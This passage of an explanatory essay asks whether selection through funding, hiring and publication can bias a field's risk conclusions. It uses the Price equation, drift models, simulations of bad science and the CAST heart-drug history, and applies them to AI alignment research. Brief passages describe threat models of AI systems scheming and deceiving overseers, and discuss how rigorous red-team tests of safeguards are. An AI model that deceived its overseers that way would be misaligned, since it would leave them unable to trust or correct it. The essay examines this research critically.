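# Can Undirected Selection Bias a Research Field's Conclusions About Risk?

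## What does selection on a research field mean?

The average opinion in a research field can change because researchers revise their views after learning something from an experiment or an argument. It can also change because the field comes to contain different people. If groups that hold one view get more money, jobs and students than groups that hold another, their view will eventually become the common one, even if no researcher ever changes their mind. This process is called selection, a term from biology, and it changes a field's make-up because some methods or views leave more successors than others. Selection is undirected when it favours a conclusion that neither the researchers nor their funders aim at.

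In a field that studies a danger, the two kinds of change are easy to confuse. If experts on a product come to think it safer than they used to, outsiders will probably take that as evidence about the product, but it may only reflect a change in who studies it.

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and of what could go wrong if they do not. The question of selection arises in this field because AI companies fund, employ and give access to many of the people who study the danger of the companies' own products.

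Much of the disagreement in the field is over threat models, which are accounts of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and by which steps. In one, a criminal uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen. In another, an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended and deceives the people who oversee it. Threat models differ in what companies would need to do in response, and some lead to remedies that let a company keep building and selling, so a researcher's choice of threat model could be linked to their prospects.

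### How a method leaves successors

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) describe how research methods pass from person to person. They pass directly when graduate students learn a laboratory's habits and then start their own laboratories, and indirectly when researchers copy successful people they may never have met. Hiring strengthens both routes. Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022) point out in *The Cultural Evolution of Science* that a famous scientist may place many students in prominent jobs, and the students bring their teacher's methods with them. Most new tenure-track posts go to graduates of a few elite universities, according to research that Smaldino and McElreath cite, so the habits of a few departments can spread through a discipline.

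For this traffic to amount to selection, three conditions must hold. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave their standard statement for living things, and they carry over to research groups with little change:

- Variation: groups use different methods or hold different views.
- Inheritance: the people a group trains or influences tend to take over its methods and views.
- Differences in success: groups with some methods or views leave more successors than groups with others.

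A group's fitness is the number of successors its methods leave. The term does not imply merit, so a method can be very fit and still be quite wrong.

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) specified no mechanism of inheritance and explicitly allowed for cultural inheritance. He also denied that selection requires competition for a scarce resource. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection can therefore act on a research field even when money is plentiful and every group is growing, as long as some groups grow faster than others and hold different beliefs from the slower-growing ones.

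Selection also doesn't require anyone to cheat or act strategically. Smaldino and McElreath assume that every scientist in their model has complete integrity, and that those who publish more leave more successors. Other modellers replace publications with a company's grants, and use the term "industrial selection" when the money goes to researchers whose existing methods suit the industry.

Methodological bias is the tendency of an honestly applied method to give results on one side of the truth. Someone who estimates a harm only from recorded accidents will tend to underestimate it if many accidents go unrecorded. Someone who asks specialists to imagine disasters may well overestimate it. Even if both work with perfect care, the field's average estimate will shift toward one researcher's results if that researcher ends up with more students.

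### Who is in the field, and what each member says

Money and position can affect a field by changing what its members do or who its members are. An influence effect occurs when money or position changes what a given researcher says. Wu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who picks a safe, publishable topic over a risky one to get tenure. A composition effect occurs when the field's average view changes because of who enters, leaves or grows. Smaldino and McElreath explain the difference with giraffes, whose necks grew longer over the generations because long-necked animals had more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched their necks.

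The distinction affects which defences work. A researcher at a company might truthfully say, "I held this view before anyone paid me, and nobody has ever told me what to write." That is a good answer to a charge of influence, but it has no bearing on a composition effect. Every member of a field could truthfully say the same, and the field could still lean heavily to one side if people who held a different view were never hired.

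The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection explains why a group contains the members it does, but not why each member is as they are. If a laboratory hires only people who think a certain risk is small, its hiring policy explains why the staff consists of such people. But each employee holds that view because of their own reading, teachers and experiments, and may have excellent reasons for it.

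Philosophers still dispute Sober's claim about organisms. As Helgeson (2015) describes it in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, the claim is that selection may explain why this long-necked giraffe exists rather than a short-necked one, but not why this giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one, since under different selection it would never have been born. Opponents such as Karen Neander hold that selection can explain an individual's traits. Helgeson doesn't take a position, but argues that both sides must explain what makes an animal in an imagined history the same animal as the actual one.

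Researchers differ from giraffes on this point because a student exists before choosing a supervisor. If groups using the other method had offered more places, the same student might have learned that method, so the number of places helps explain why this student thinks as he does. Sober's distinction fits training less well than it fits the hiring and funding of people who have already formed their views.

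### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later took up evolutionary theory, found a way to split any change in an average into a part due to selection and a remainder. In words close to his, the change in the average equals the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by mean fitness, plus the fitness-weighted average change between parent and successor:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

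For a research field, the symbols mean the following.

- z is the trait of a group, here its estimate of how likely some harm is.
- z̄ is the average of z over all groups, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation of groups to the next.
- w is a group's fitness, the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and estimate. It is positive if groups with high estimates tend to leave more successors, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if the two have no linear association.
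- Δz is the difference between a group's estimate and the average estimate of its successors.
- E(w Δz) is the average over all groups of w times Δz, so that a group with many successors counts for more.

The covariance term is the selection term, and the other is the transmission term. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any population and makes no predictions.

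In an invented example, ten groups study the same harm. Five use a method that puts its probability at 10%, and five use one that puts it at 30%, so the field's average is 20%. Each group using the first method trains three successors, and each group using the second trains two. The successors keep their teachers' method and then replace them.

Average fitness is 2.5. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of the two averages. The average of w times z is (3 × 10 + 2 × 30) / 2 = 45, and the product of the averages is 2.5 × 20 = 50, so the covariance is −5. Dividing by the average fitness gives a selection term of −2 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every successor agrees with its teacher, so the average falls from 20% to 18%. A direct count gives the same answer, since fifteen groups now say 10% and ten say 30%.

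If the two rates of training stay as they are, the field develops like this:

| Generation | Groups at 10% | Groups at 30% | Field's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 135 | 40 | 14.6% |
| 4 | 405 | 80 | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1,215 | 160 | 12.3% |

After five generations the average estimate is about 12.3%, though no one has changed their mind or driven out the pessimists. The pessimists' groups have grown in number from 5 to 160, and a visitor to one of them would see a thriving school of thought.

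The true probability of the harm appears nowhere in the calculation. If it is 10%, the field has moved towards the truth by luck. If it is 30%, the field began 10 points too low and is now almost 18 points too low. If it is 20%, both methods are biased, the average was exactly right at the start, and selection has spoiled it. The direction depends only on which groups train more successors. (Selection would track the truth if accurate groups trained more successors because they were accurate, which is how one would hope science works.)

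The same arithmetic can be applied to the yearly count of papers or people in a field. If z is 1 for a group that works on a certain threat model and 0 for a group that does not, the average of z is the share of groups working on it. Selection can change this share, and with it the field's focus, even where nobody has estimated the risk numerically.

Gardner also shows that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a straight line fitted to relative fitness against the trait. So for a given slope, selection shifts the field's average more when there is more disagreement, and not at all when everyone agrees. In the table, the steps shrink from 2 points to about 1 as the 30% groups become a small minority.

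The example's least realistic assumption is that the transmission term is zero. Suppose instead that each successor looks at newer evidence and settles on a figure two percentage points above its teacher's. The transmission term is then +2, which cancels the selection term, so the average stays at 20% even though selection has shifted the make-up of the field to 60:40.

A trend can also arise without selection, or despite selection in the opposite direction. Nettle (2020) showed this in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking songs from five predecessors. In one simulation, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In another, they chose singers at random but remembered songs as slightly simpler than they were. In the third, they preferred singers with complicated songs but forgot so much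 that songs still became simpler. Complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three. A falling estimate of harm could likewise come from selection for low estimates, from something other than selection, or from selection for high estimates that something else outweighed.

The transmission term of the Price equation combines honest learning from evidence with influence effects, such as a student adjusting a figure to please an employer, and the equation does not separate the two. Imitation adds a further complication, because when an established researcher adopts a famous group's method, Nettle's way of counting credits that group with a successor, although the researcher has in fact changed his mind. People who arrive from other disciplines have no parent group. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points to an extended version of the equation, by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, that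 allows for immigrants, and a young field that recruits from outside would need it.

Some scholars doubt that selection explains much in culture. Nettle argues that people transform what they learn far more than cells alter the genes they copy, and Lewens (2024), in *Cultural Selection*, argues that we can explain how practices become well adapted without appealing to selection. Both are mainly asking where refined, useful practices come from. A biased average is much easier to explain, because a lasting difference in the number of successors is enough to produce one. Evidence is needed to show whether a given field has such a difference.

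### Drift

A field's make-up can also change by chance alone, which is called drift. For example, one group's best student might leave to work at a bank, while another group's head might happen to meet a donor at dinner. Such accidents don't consistently favour any view, but in a small field they can still make one view dominant.

The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, makes this exact. Imagine ten groups, all equally fit. At each step, one randomly picked group trains a successor and one randomly picked group closes, so the number stays at ten. If nobody invents new views, one view must eventually take over. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) gives i/N as the chance that a view starting with i of N groups takes over, so a view held by one group in ten has a one-in-ten chance. This is because, if the process runs long enough,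 every surviving group descends from a single one of the original ten, and since all are equally fit, each has the same chance of being that ancestor.

Change takes much longer in a larger field. When a view that starts with one group does take over a field of N groups, it takes N × (N − 1) steps on average in this model. For ten groups that is 90 steps, or nine turnovers of the whole field, and for 1,000 groups it is 999 turnovers. In *The propagation of a cultural or biological trait by neutral genetic drift*, Blythe used similar mathematics to study language change and questioned whether drift alone could change a large population, since it would take far too long.

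In a small field, though, drift can easily outweigh selection. In the illustration, ten groups were split evenly between 10% and 30%. If each of ten new groups copies one of them at random, the standard deviation of the new average is about 3 percentage points. That is more than the 2-point fall that selection produced, so a single fall from 20% to 18% would be no evidence of selection. With 1,000 groups the standard deviation is about 0.3 points, and the same fall would be very hard to explain by chance. Counting groups can be misleading, because a field with hundreds of researchers and three funders may drift as much as a very small one if each funder's tastes determine what its grantees work on.

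Bentley (2008), in *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary*, looked for selection in real research by tracking the keywords of papers that cited four influential works, two from the physical sciences and two from the social sciences. His null hypothesis was random copying, in which a word's chance of being used depends only on its current popularity. In the social-science literatures, the five most popular keywords kept changing, as expected under random copying. In the physical-science literatures, they almost stopped changing, which he interpreted as a sign of selection.

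Keywords are very different from beliefs about risk, and some of the contrast may arise because many physics journals make authors choose keywords from a fixed list. More generally, *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of such work, reports the objection that processes other than drift can produce the same distributions as random copying, so a field may be under selection even if its statistics look like chance.

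## Can career rewards spread worse methods?

In the invented example of ten groups, one method left more successors than the other. In a real field, publication is an obvious candidate for the cause of such a difference. Universities tend to hire and promote people who publish a lot, and journals prefer positive results, which support the hypothesis under test. A method that produces positive results quickly should therefore spread, whether or not the results are true. Smaldino and McElreath tested this argument with a simulation in which researchers never cheat and never change their methods to get ahead.

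### The simulation

The simulation contains 100 laboratories, each with its own power and effort. Power (W) is the probability that a laboratory gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It covers the whole investigation, from design to interpretation, not just the statistical test. Effort (e) runs from 1 to 100 and represents the care a laboratory takes to avoid accepting false hypotheses as true.

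In each time step, every laboratory goes through the same stages:

1. It starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Careful work takes longer, so laboratories with high effort start fewer studies.
2. It picks a new hypothesis, which is true with probability b = 0.1. This is the base rate.
3. It tests the hypothesis. A true one gives a positive result with probability W. A false one gives a positive result with probability W/(1 + (1 − W)e), the false positive rate.
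4. If the result is positive, the laboratory publishes it and earns one point. Negative results on new hypotheses never appear in print.

Then the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It again draws ten at random and creates a new laboratory from the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's traits, with occasional small random changes.

Under the formula for false positives, a laboratory that increases its power also raises its false positive rate unless it puts in more effort. It could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but its false positive rate would then be 100%.

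The simulations begin with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, so the false positive rate is 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × 75) = 5%. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true. Tests come out positive for 80 of these and for 45 of the 900 false ones, so 45 of the 125 positive results are false, a false discovery rate of 36%. If effort drops to 15, the false positive rate rises to 0.8/4 = 20%. There are then 180 false positives and still 80 true ones, so the false discovery rate is 69%.

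| Effort | False positive rate | Studies per step | Positive results per step | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 0.625 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 0.765 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1 | 0.68 | 88% |

(The 2016 paper prints the first two efforts as 0.75 and 0.15, which don't fit its own formula. Smaldino and McElreath (2023), in their *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, give 75 and 15.)

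The laboratory at effort 15 publishes about two and a half times as much as the one at effort 75. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, about 0.06 per step compared with 0.05, because it tests more hypotheses. A hiring committee that counts papers would have good reason to prefer its students.

When Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power evolve, power and the false positive rate both rose to 100%, so every hypothesis tested positive. They call this case unrealistic because no laboratory would get away with confirming every hypothesis. When they fixed power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, effort fell towards its minimum over a million steps and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

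The size of the effect depends on the base rate. If half of all tested hypotheses were true, the laboratory at effort 15 would publish only about 1.4 times as much as the careful one, and 20% of its positive results would be false instead of 69%. Smaldino and McElreath say that nobody can currently calculate the base rate accurately, but they guess that it is well below 10% in many fields. In a field that studies risk, the base rate is the share of suspected dangers that are real, which is often in dispute.

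Real journals publish some negative results, but the model's assumption isn't far off for some literatures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites Scheel and colleagues, who found positive results in 96% of standard psychology papers but 44% of Registered Reports, a format in which the journal commits to publishing whatever the outcome. The paper also cites a review of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them, the new method reportedly beat traditional ones, but 79% of those claims relied on comparison with a weak baseline.

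A preference for positive results can distort a literature even if no laboratory changes its methods. In *Publish or Perish*, Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) simulated journals that print a fifth of the reports written by honest scientists, who sample uncertain options. The more weight the journals gave to positive or surprising reports, the further the published record moved from the truth. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the next generation of researchers also inherits the methods that led to publication.

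### Why replication did not stop the decline

The obvious remedy is to repeat published studies and penalize laboratories whose findings fail to replicate. Smaldino and McElreath modeled this remedy under assumptions that favored it. Every replication could be published and earned half a point. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points, a hundred times what the finding had earned.

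*The natural selection of bad science* first let laboratories inherit different rates of replication, starting at 1%, and reported that the average rose to about 8% while effort collapsed. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the 8% came from a programming error, which made every laboratory replicate at the starting rate, whatever rate it had inherited. In the repaired version, replication rose to nearly 100% of all studies after about 730,000 steps and then declined. The false positive rate still ended at about 67%, the value the formula gives for minimum effort.

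The payoffs explain the detour. A replication always earned half a point, whereas a careful laboratory got a positive result from only one new hypothesis in eight, so replicating earned more at first. Effort still fell, because a quick replication earned as much as a slow one. Leaving penalties aside, testing new hypotheses earns more than replicating once over half of them come out positive, which happens when effort drops below about 4. By then, most positive results are false.

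Smaldino and McElreath also ran simulations in which they fixed the share of replications at 25% or 50%. The programming error doesn't affect these runs, and Kohrt and colleagues reproduced them. Effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful laboratories (effort 75) with careless ones (effort 15) without evolution. With enough replication, the careful laboratories had the higher average score, but the highest individual scores still went to careless laboratories that had, by luck, avoided a failed replication. Only the highest scorer in each group of ten founds a new laboratory, so the average has little effect on which methods spread.

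The penalty is also very rare. Replicators in the simulation choose at random from a literature of up to a million results. Even if half of all studies are replications, 100 laboratories carry out at most 50 replications per step, or about 5,000 over a laboratory's average lifespan of 100 steps. Once the literature is full, a given paper therefore has at most about a 1-in-200 chance of being tested before the laboratory that published it closes. Replicators who concentrated on influential or suspicious claims would catch many more errors, so the result is stronger evidence against random replication than against replication in general.

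### Evidence from real research

Smaldino and McElreath offer evidence that something like this has happened to statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. Power is only one part of what W stands for in the model. The statistician and psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies were too small, and others repeated the warning for decades. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011 in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, so a typical study would miss such an effect about three times out of four. Power did not rise over that period, and the year of publication explained about 0.1% of the variation.

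Selection would produce this pattern, but so would researchers knowingly running small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath concede that the evidence can't separate the two explanations, and they suspect that both contribute.

The stagnation has since ended, at least in psychology. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (Bogdan, 2025) examined 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and found statistically stronger results in every branch of the discipline. According to Bogdan's summary for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, the median sample in social psychology grew from 80–100 participants to about 250. Articles with strong results now attract more citations and appear more often in top journals.

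This is a problem for anyone who reads the model as a forecast of steady decay, but much less so for the underlying argument, because journals changed what they rewarded and methods improved. It is less clear whether career rewards changed too. Bogdan found that researchers at the highest-ranked universities tend to publish the weakest results, although about two-thirds of that association comes from their preference for expensive and subtle topics. Smaldino and McElreath themselves note that good work survives in many fields because employers also care about the quality and importance of research. They also did not test the model across its full range of settings.

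### When effort pays

Other modellers have added random audits, funding lotteries or, in Akerlof and Michaillat's case, tenure committees that prefer candidates who work on similar topics to their own. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed what effort does. In the original model, effort only costs a laboratory publications. Stewart and Plotkin's laboratories can also spend it on theory and on reading the earlier literature, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. The probability that a chosen hypothesis is true is

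P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1))/e

At minimum effort this equals b₀, and it climbs towards b₁ as effort grows. Stewart and Plotkin ran three versions with 100 laboratories and no replication:

- All hypotheses were weak, with a 1% chance of being true. Effort collapsed.
- All hypotheses were strong, with a 25% chance. Effort collapsed again.
- Laboratories could move from 1% towards 25% by making an effort. Effort rose, and false positives fell almost to the lowest rate that the field's techniques allowed.

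Surprisingly, free access to good hypotheses didn't help in the second version, because laboratories then gained nothing from effort. In the third version, a laboratory that cut its effort slightly would choose worse hypotheses but still test them fairly strictly, so it would have less to publish.

But the good outcome is stable only against small changes. Suppose that techniques are fully effective, that rigour causes no true findings to be missed, and that effort slows work as much as in the original model. With the settings of the third version, a laboratory at effort 7 then publishes about 0.21 results per step. At effort 2 it publishes about 0.19, so a laboratory that cuts corners gradually publishes less. At effort 1 it declares every hypothesis true and publishes one result per step, nearly five times as many as the careful laboratory. Selection would strongly favour any respectable-looking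 way to jump straight to effort 1. Stewart and Plotkin also show that the bad outcome remains stable whenever a new result is rewarded at least as much as a replication.

Their good outcome also requires techniques that can keep false positives low and theory that can separate strong hypotheses from weak ones. Replication can make up for some weakness in either, and a policy that enforces it can make the good outcome much easier to reach. Even with such a policy, the good outcome isn't reached without theory. A young field with little agreed theory is therefore more exposed to the process that Smaldino and McElreath describe than a mature one, even if its members are just as honest.

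In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found two stable outcomes, using a model of AI research in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other. Authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to win acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial checking. Low-effort papers designed to win acceptance add to reviewers' load, which makes superficial checking more attractive, and superficial checking makes those papers more rewarding to write. Once both habits are common enough, neither side gains by changing alone. The same rules can support good research in one community and poor research in another, depending on where each started. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so their model doesn't establish which state AI research is in.

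### Work that students cannot repeat

Selection can also change which questions a field asks. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted Smaldino and McElreath's simulation to compare safe and risky research. Half of the 100 laboratories begin as conservative, with projects that succeed 80% of the time and earn one point. The other half take on risky projects, which earn between 2 and 20 points if they succeed, depending on the simulation. Their success rates are much lower and vary between laboratories, and many of these laboratories never succeed.

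One might expect the strategy with the higher average payoff to win. In one set of simulations, however, the two strategies won equally often when risky work earned only about 0.5 points per round on average, against 0.8 for safe work. A few risk-takers did so well that they topped the rankings, and the top laboratories train the next generation. Fiercer competition made risky work spread more, contrary to the common view that competition makes science timid. (It may still make individual scientists timid, because a risky project can be a bad bet for one person and yet spread through the students of the few who succeed.)

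The outcome changes if success is hard to pass on. An economist who builds models of household bargaining can teach students to build them too, but, as O'Connor remarks, it is less clear that a student of Einstein can repeat his successes. In the model, when students of risk-takers drew a new chance of success instead of inheriting their teacher's, conservative laboratories tended to take over.

O'Connor presents this as a possibility, not as a finding about any actual discipline. It matters for the study of risk because, as she notes, the philosopher Adrian Currie has argued that research on threats to human survival needs especially innovative methods. If the best work on an unprecedented threat depends on rare insight, few researchers may be able to continue it, while many may continue a standard test that any competent student can apply to the next product. The field would then gradually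 learn more about the dangers that suit standard tests and less about the others, even if every published test were accurate.

### Which way the bias points

None of these models contains a preference for alarming or reassuring conclusions. Selection in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation favours publishable positive results, and what counts as one depends on how a field frames its hypotheses.

If researchers test claims of the form "this product causes that harm" and 10% of the claims are true, laboratories at effort 75 will report harm in 12.5% of cases, those at effort 15 in 26%, and those at minimum effort in 68%. The field overstates danger, and does so more as careless methods spread. If the claims were instead "this safeguard prevents that harm" and the numbers stayed the same, the field would overstate safety to the same degree.

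Some research on AI fits the first description. An AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, and an experiment that catches a system doing this makes a striking paper. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers at the time collected impressive anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every exchange another chimpanzee, Nim, had with his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it.

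Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdote in the scheming literature, along with missing control conditions and weak theory. They think the research isn't rigorous enough to support strong claims either way, and they say they take the risk seriously. Their criticism shows that these methods could produce false alarms, but it doesn't show that the alarms are false, and it isn't direct evidence of selection. In their account, ape-language research failed because of hype, researcher bias, loose methods and, perhaps most importantly, the lack of an adequate theory. They attribute the bias to the researchers' ambition and attachment to their animals, not to some groups training more students than others. Terrace's negative result was also published, and it ended most of the field's funding, so a thorough enough refutation can sometimes succeed.

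Tests of safeguards fit the second description. Suppose that a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attacks, and that a laboratory will call it effective if it sees no failures. The chance of seeing none in 300 attacks is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 attacks. Effort here is the number of attacks, so a laboratory that stops at 300 finishes sooner and has more good news to publish. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues more generally that the value of a clean result depends on the harm rate and the sample size. It gives the example of early drug approvals, which treated small trials without observed harm as evidence of safety. Thalidomide was among the failures that followed.

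Small studies can therefore support either conclusion. If journals reward finding harm, researchers can run many small studies and publish the ones that happen to find it. If an employer or regulator rewards finding no harm, one small study is usually enough, because at a power of 0.24 it will miss a small but real harm about three times in four.

A field may reward both papers that announce dangers and papers that announce remedies. Breaking a published safeguard is also a positive result, and if enough researchers do it, they could cancel much of the bias towards safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research should reward this work as highly as original discovery, but says that in mainstream AI the incentives to break published results are weak and independent replication is uncommon. The net direction of the bias depends on whether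 more of a field's successful papers announce dangers or remedies, and on which kind other researchers try harder to overturn.

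## Can selective funding mislead honest scientists?

In the models above, journals and hiring committees decide which laboratories prosper. A company that funds research can also decide this, and it has a stake in the results. The main example in the philosophical literature is a class of heart drugs that American doctors prescribed widely in the 1980s.

Many sudden deaths begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia. In 1978 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown told a meeting of American cardiologists that suppressing certain extra heartbeats with drugs might prevent some of these deaths. According to *The Fundamental Antagonism* (Holman, 2015), Lown knew that the drugs could also trigger dangerous rhythms, so he sorted arrhythmias into five grades and recommended treating only the two most severe. That ruled out nearly 85% of the patients manufacturers hoped to sell to.

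Cardiologists also disagreed about how to test the drugs. Lown's group counted deaths, which takes years and a lot of money. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle counted extra heartbeats, which takes days or weeks. Their count was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It was a respectable choice at the time. Among patients who happened to be wearing heart monitors when they died, about 80% had recorded the kind of runaway rhythm that extra beats can set off.

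Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that drug companies shifted the whole field towards the surrogate by choosing whom to work with. The companies approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs. One speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive", and another argued that Lown's grades were unsuitable for research. Cardiologists with other views attended but did not present. Over the next few years, suppression of extra beats became the default measure, even among researchers without industry money.

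After a patient on the drug encainide developed a rapid heartbeat that was extremely hard to reverse, Winkle reviewed 140 other cases and found ten more serious incidents, some fatal. Three journals rejected his paper before a fourth, whose editor he knew, accepted it. He began studying the drugs more rigorously, and the companies funding him cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, by contrast, recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with industry, and he kept his funding, published prolifically and sat on FDA advisory panels.

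In 1987 the US National Institutes of Health began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which counted deaths. The investigators first gave every patient a drug and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate outcome. It did in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

*Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or a similar drug, flecainide, had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, Journal Watch reported, 63 of 755 patients taking the drugs and 26 of 743 taking a placebo had died.

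The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. Holman cites estimates of 240,000 to 700,000 American deaths over the decade. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, by Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease. The rate fell from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990 and did not rise when sales peaked, and the analysis ruled out even 6,000 excess deaths a year. This casts serious doubt on the larger estimates, but not on the trial's finding that the field's favourite measure had indicated benefit when the drugs did harm.

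The history can't show that selection caused all of this, because marketing clearly mattered too. The manufacturer 3M persuaded the FDA to approve its drug for more patients, published one dosing trial six times under different lead authors, and paid sympathetic doctors to lecture around the country. After CAST, sales of the two discredited drugs fell, but sales of Mexitil, a related drug that the trial had not tested, rose by 45% in a year. Years of company money may also have affected its recipients' judgement. Holman and Bruner therefore built a model in which money cannot change anybody's mind.

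### The model

Holman and Bruner started from a simulation by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which scientists in a network try to find out which of two options works better. Their version has 20 scientists, and the options are to give a drug or to withhold it. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the drug does harm.

Each scientist tests whichever option currently looks better to them, on 50 to 100 patients per round. They then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. Holman and Bruner added the following features:

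- Methods differ. Scientist i sees the drug succeed at a personal rate, which the program draws from a normal distribution with mean 0.45 and variance σ². It draws the rate without the drug in the same way, around 0.5. A scientist who counts suppressed heartbeats as success would have a high rate for the drug. The variance σ² measures the community's diversity of method.
- People come and go. In each round there is a 2% chance that a randomly chosen scientist leaves. The newcomer has random beliefs but copies the method of an existing scientist k with probability Eₖ/ΣEₙ, where E is the number of trials a scientist runs per round.
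- A company pays some of them. It adds F trials per round for every scientist whose method puts the drug's success rate above 0.45 + T. In the main simulations T is 0.03, so the cut-off is 48%, and F is 0, 20 or 100.

The money buys trials and nothing else. A scientist who receives it keeps the same method and weighs evidence by the same rule.

Even without company funding (F = 0), a more diverse community was less likely to settle on withholding the drug. Funding made this worse, and 100 extra trials made it worse than 20 did. When methods did not vary (σ² = 0), they all gave the same answer, so the company had no favorable scientists to select.

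A short calculation shows why diversity matters so much. With Holman and Bruner's success rates and cut-off, the normal distribution gives these shares:

| Standard deviation of methods (σ) | Methods that qualify for funding | Methods that make the drug look better than no drug |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.10 | 38% | 36% |

A company would have to search through about 740 scientists to find one worth paying if σ = 0.01, but it would find five or six in a community of 20 if σ = 0.05.

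The last column also helps explain why diversity does harm without a funder. Newcomers copy their elders, so drift will eventually leave everyone with one founder's method. At σ = 0.05, that method has a 24% chance of favouring the drug.

Suppose 20 scientists each test the drug on 75 patients per round. Thirteen use a method that shows the true success rate of 45%, and seven use one that shows 55%. Their pooled results show a 48.5% success rate, so the community rightly prefers to withhold the drug. If the company pays for each of the seven to test 100 more patients per round, the pooled rate rises to 50.6% and the drug looks better than no drug. The chance that a newcomer copies the method that overstates the drug's success also rises, from 35% to about 56%.

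So funding works through both the volume of data and the training of successors. Holman and Bruner don't report how much each contributes. One scientist leaves every 50 rounds on average, and the community treats about 75,000 patients in that time, so funding may do much of its damage before many newcomers arrive. If so, the simulation is weaker evidence about training than about the effect of paying some people to publish more.

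The scientists are also rational only in a narrow sense, because they treat every colleague's results as equally informative. After 100 rounds, each of them would have reported on about 7,500 patients, and a gap of ten percentage points between two methods would be obvious. Real cardiologists did know that their methods differed, but knowing this doesn't settle which method is right, and nobody in the model can run a study that would settle it, such as CAST. The model therefore helps explain how a field could go wrong, but we can't use it to predict how long the error would last.

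### A funder that has to learn

The company in this model knows exactly which method each scientist uses. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real sponsor knows this, and suspected that the assumption produced the result. In their simulation, the funder has to find out which scientists are worth funding.

There are 100 scientists and 400 cycles. A scientist's study supports the true hypothesis with a personal probability, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.55, and the company wants the opposite conclusion. In each cycle the company decides whether to fund each scientist, and it learns only about those it funds. It keeps a table of values and revises them by Q-learning, a method from machine learning:

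Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

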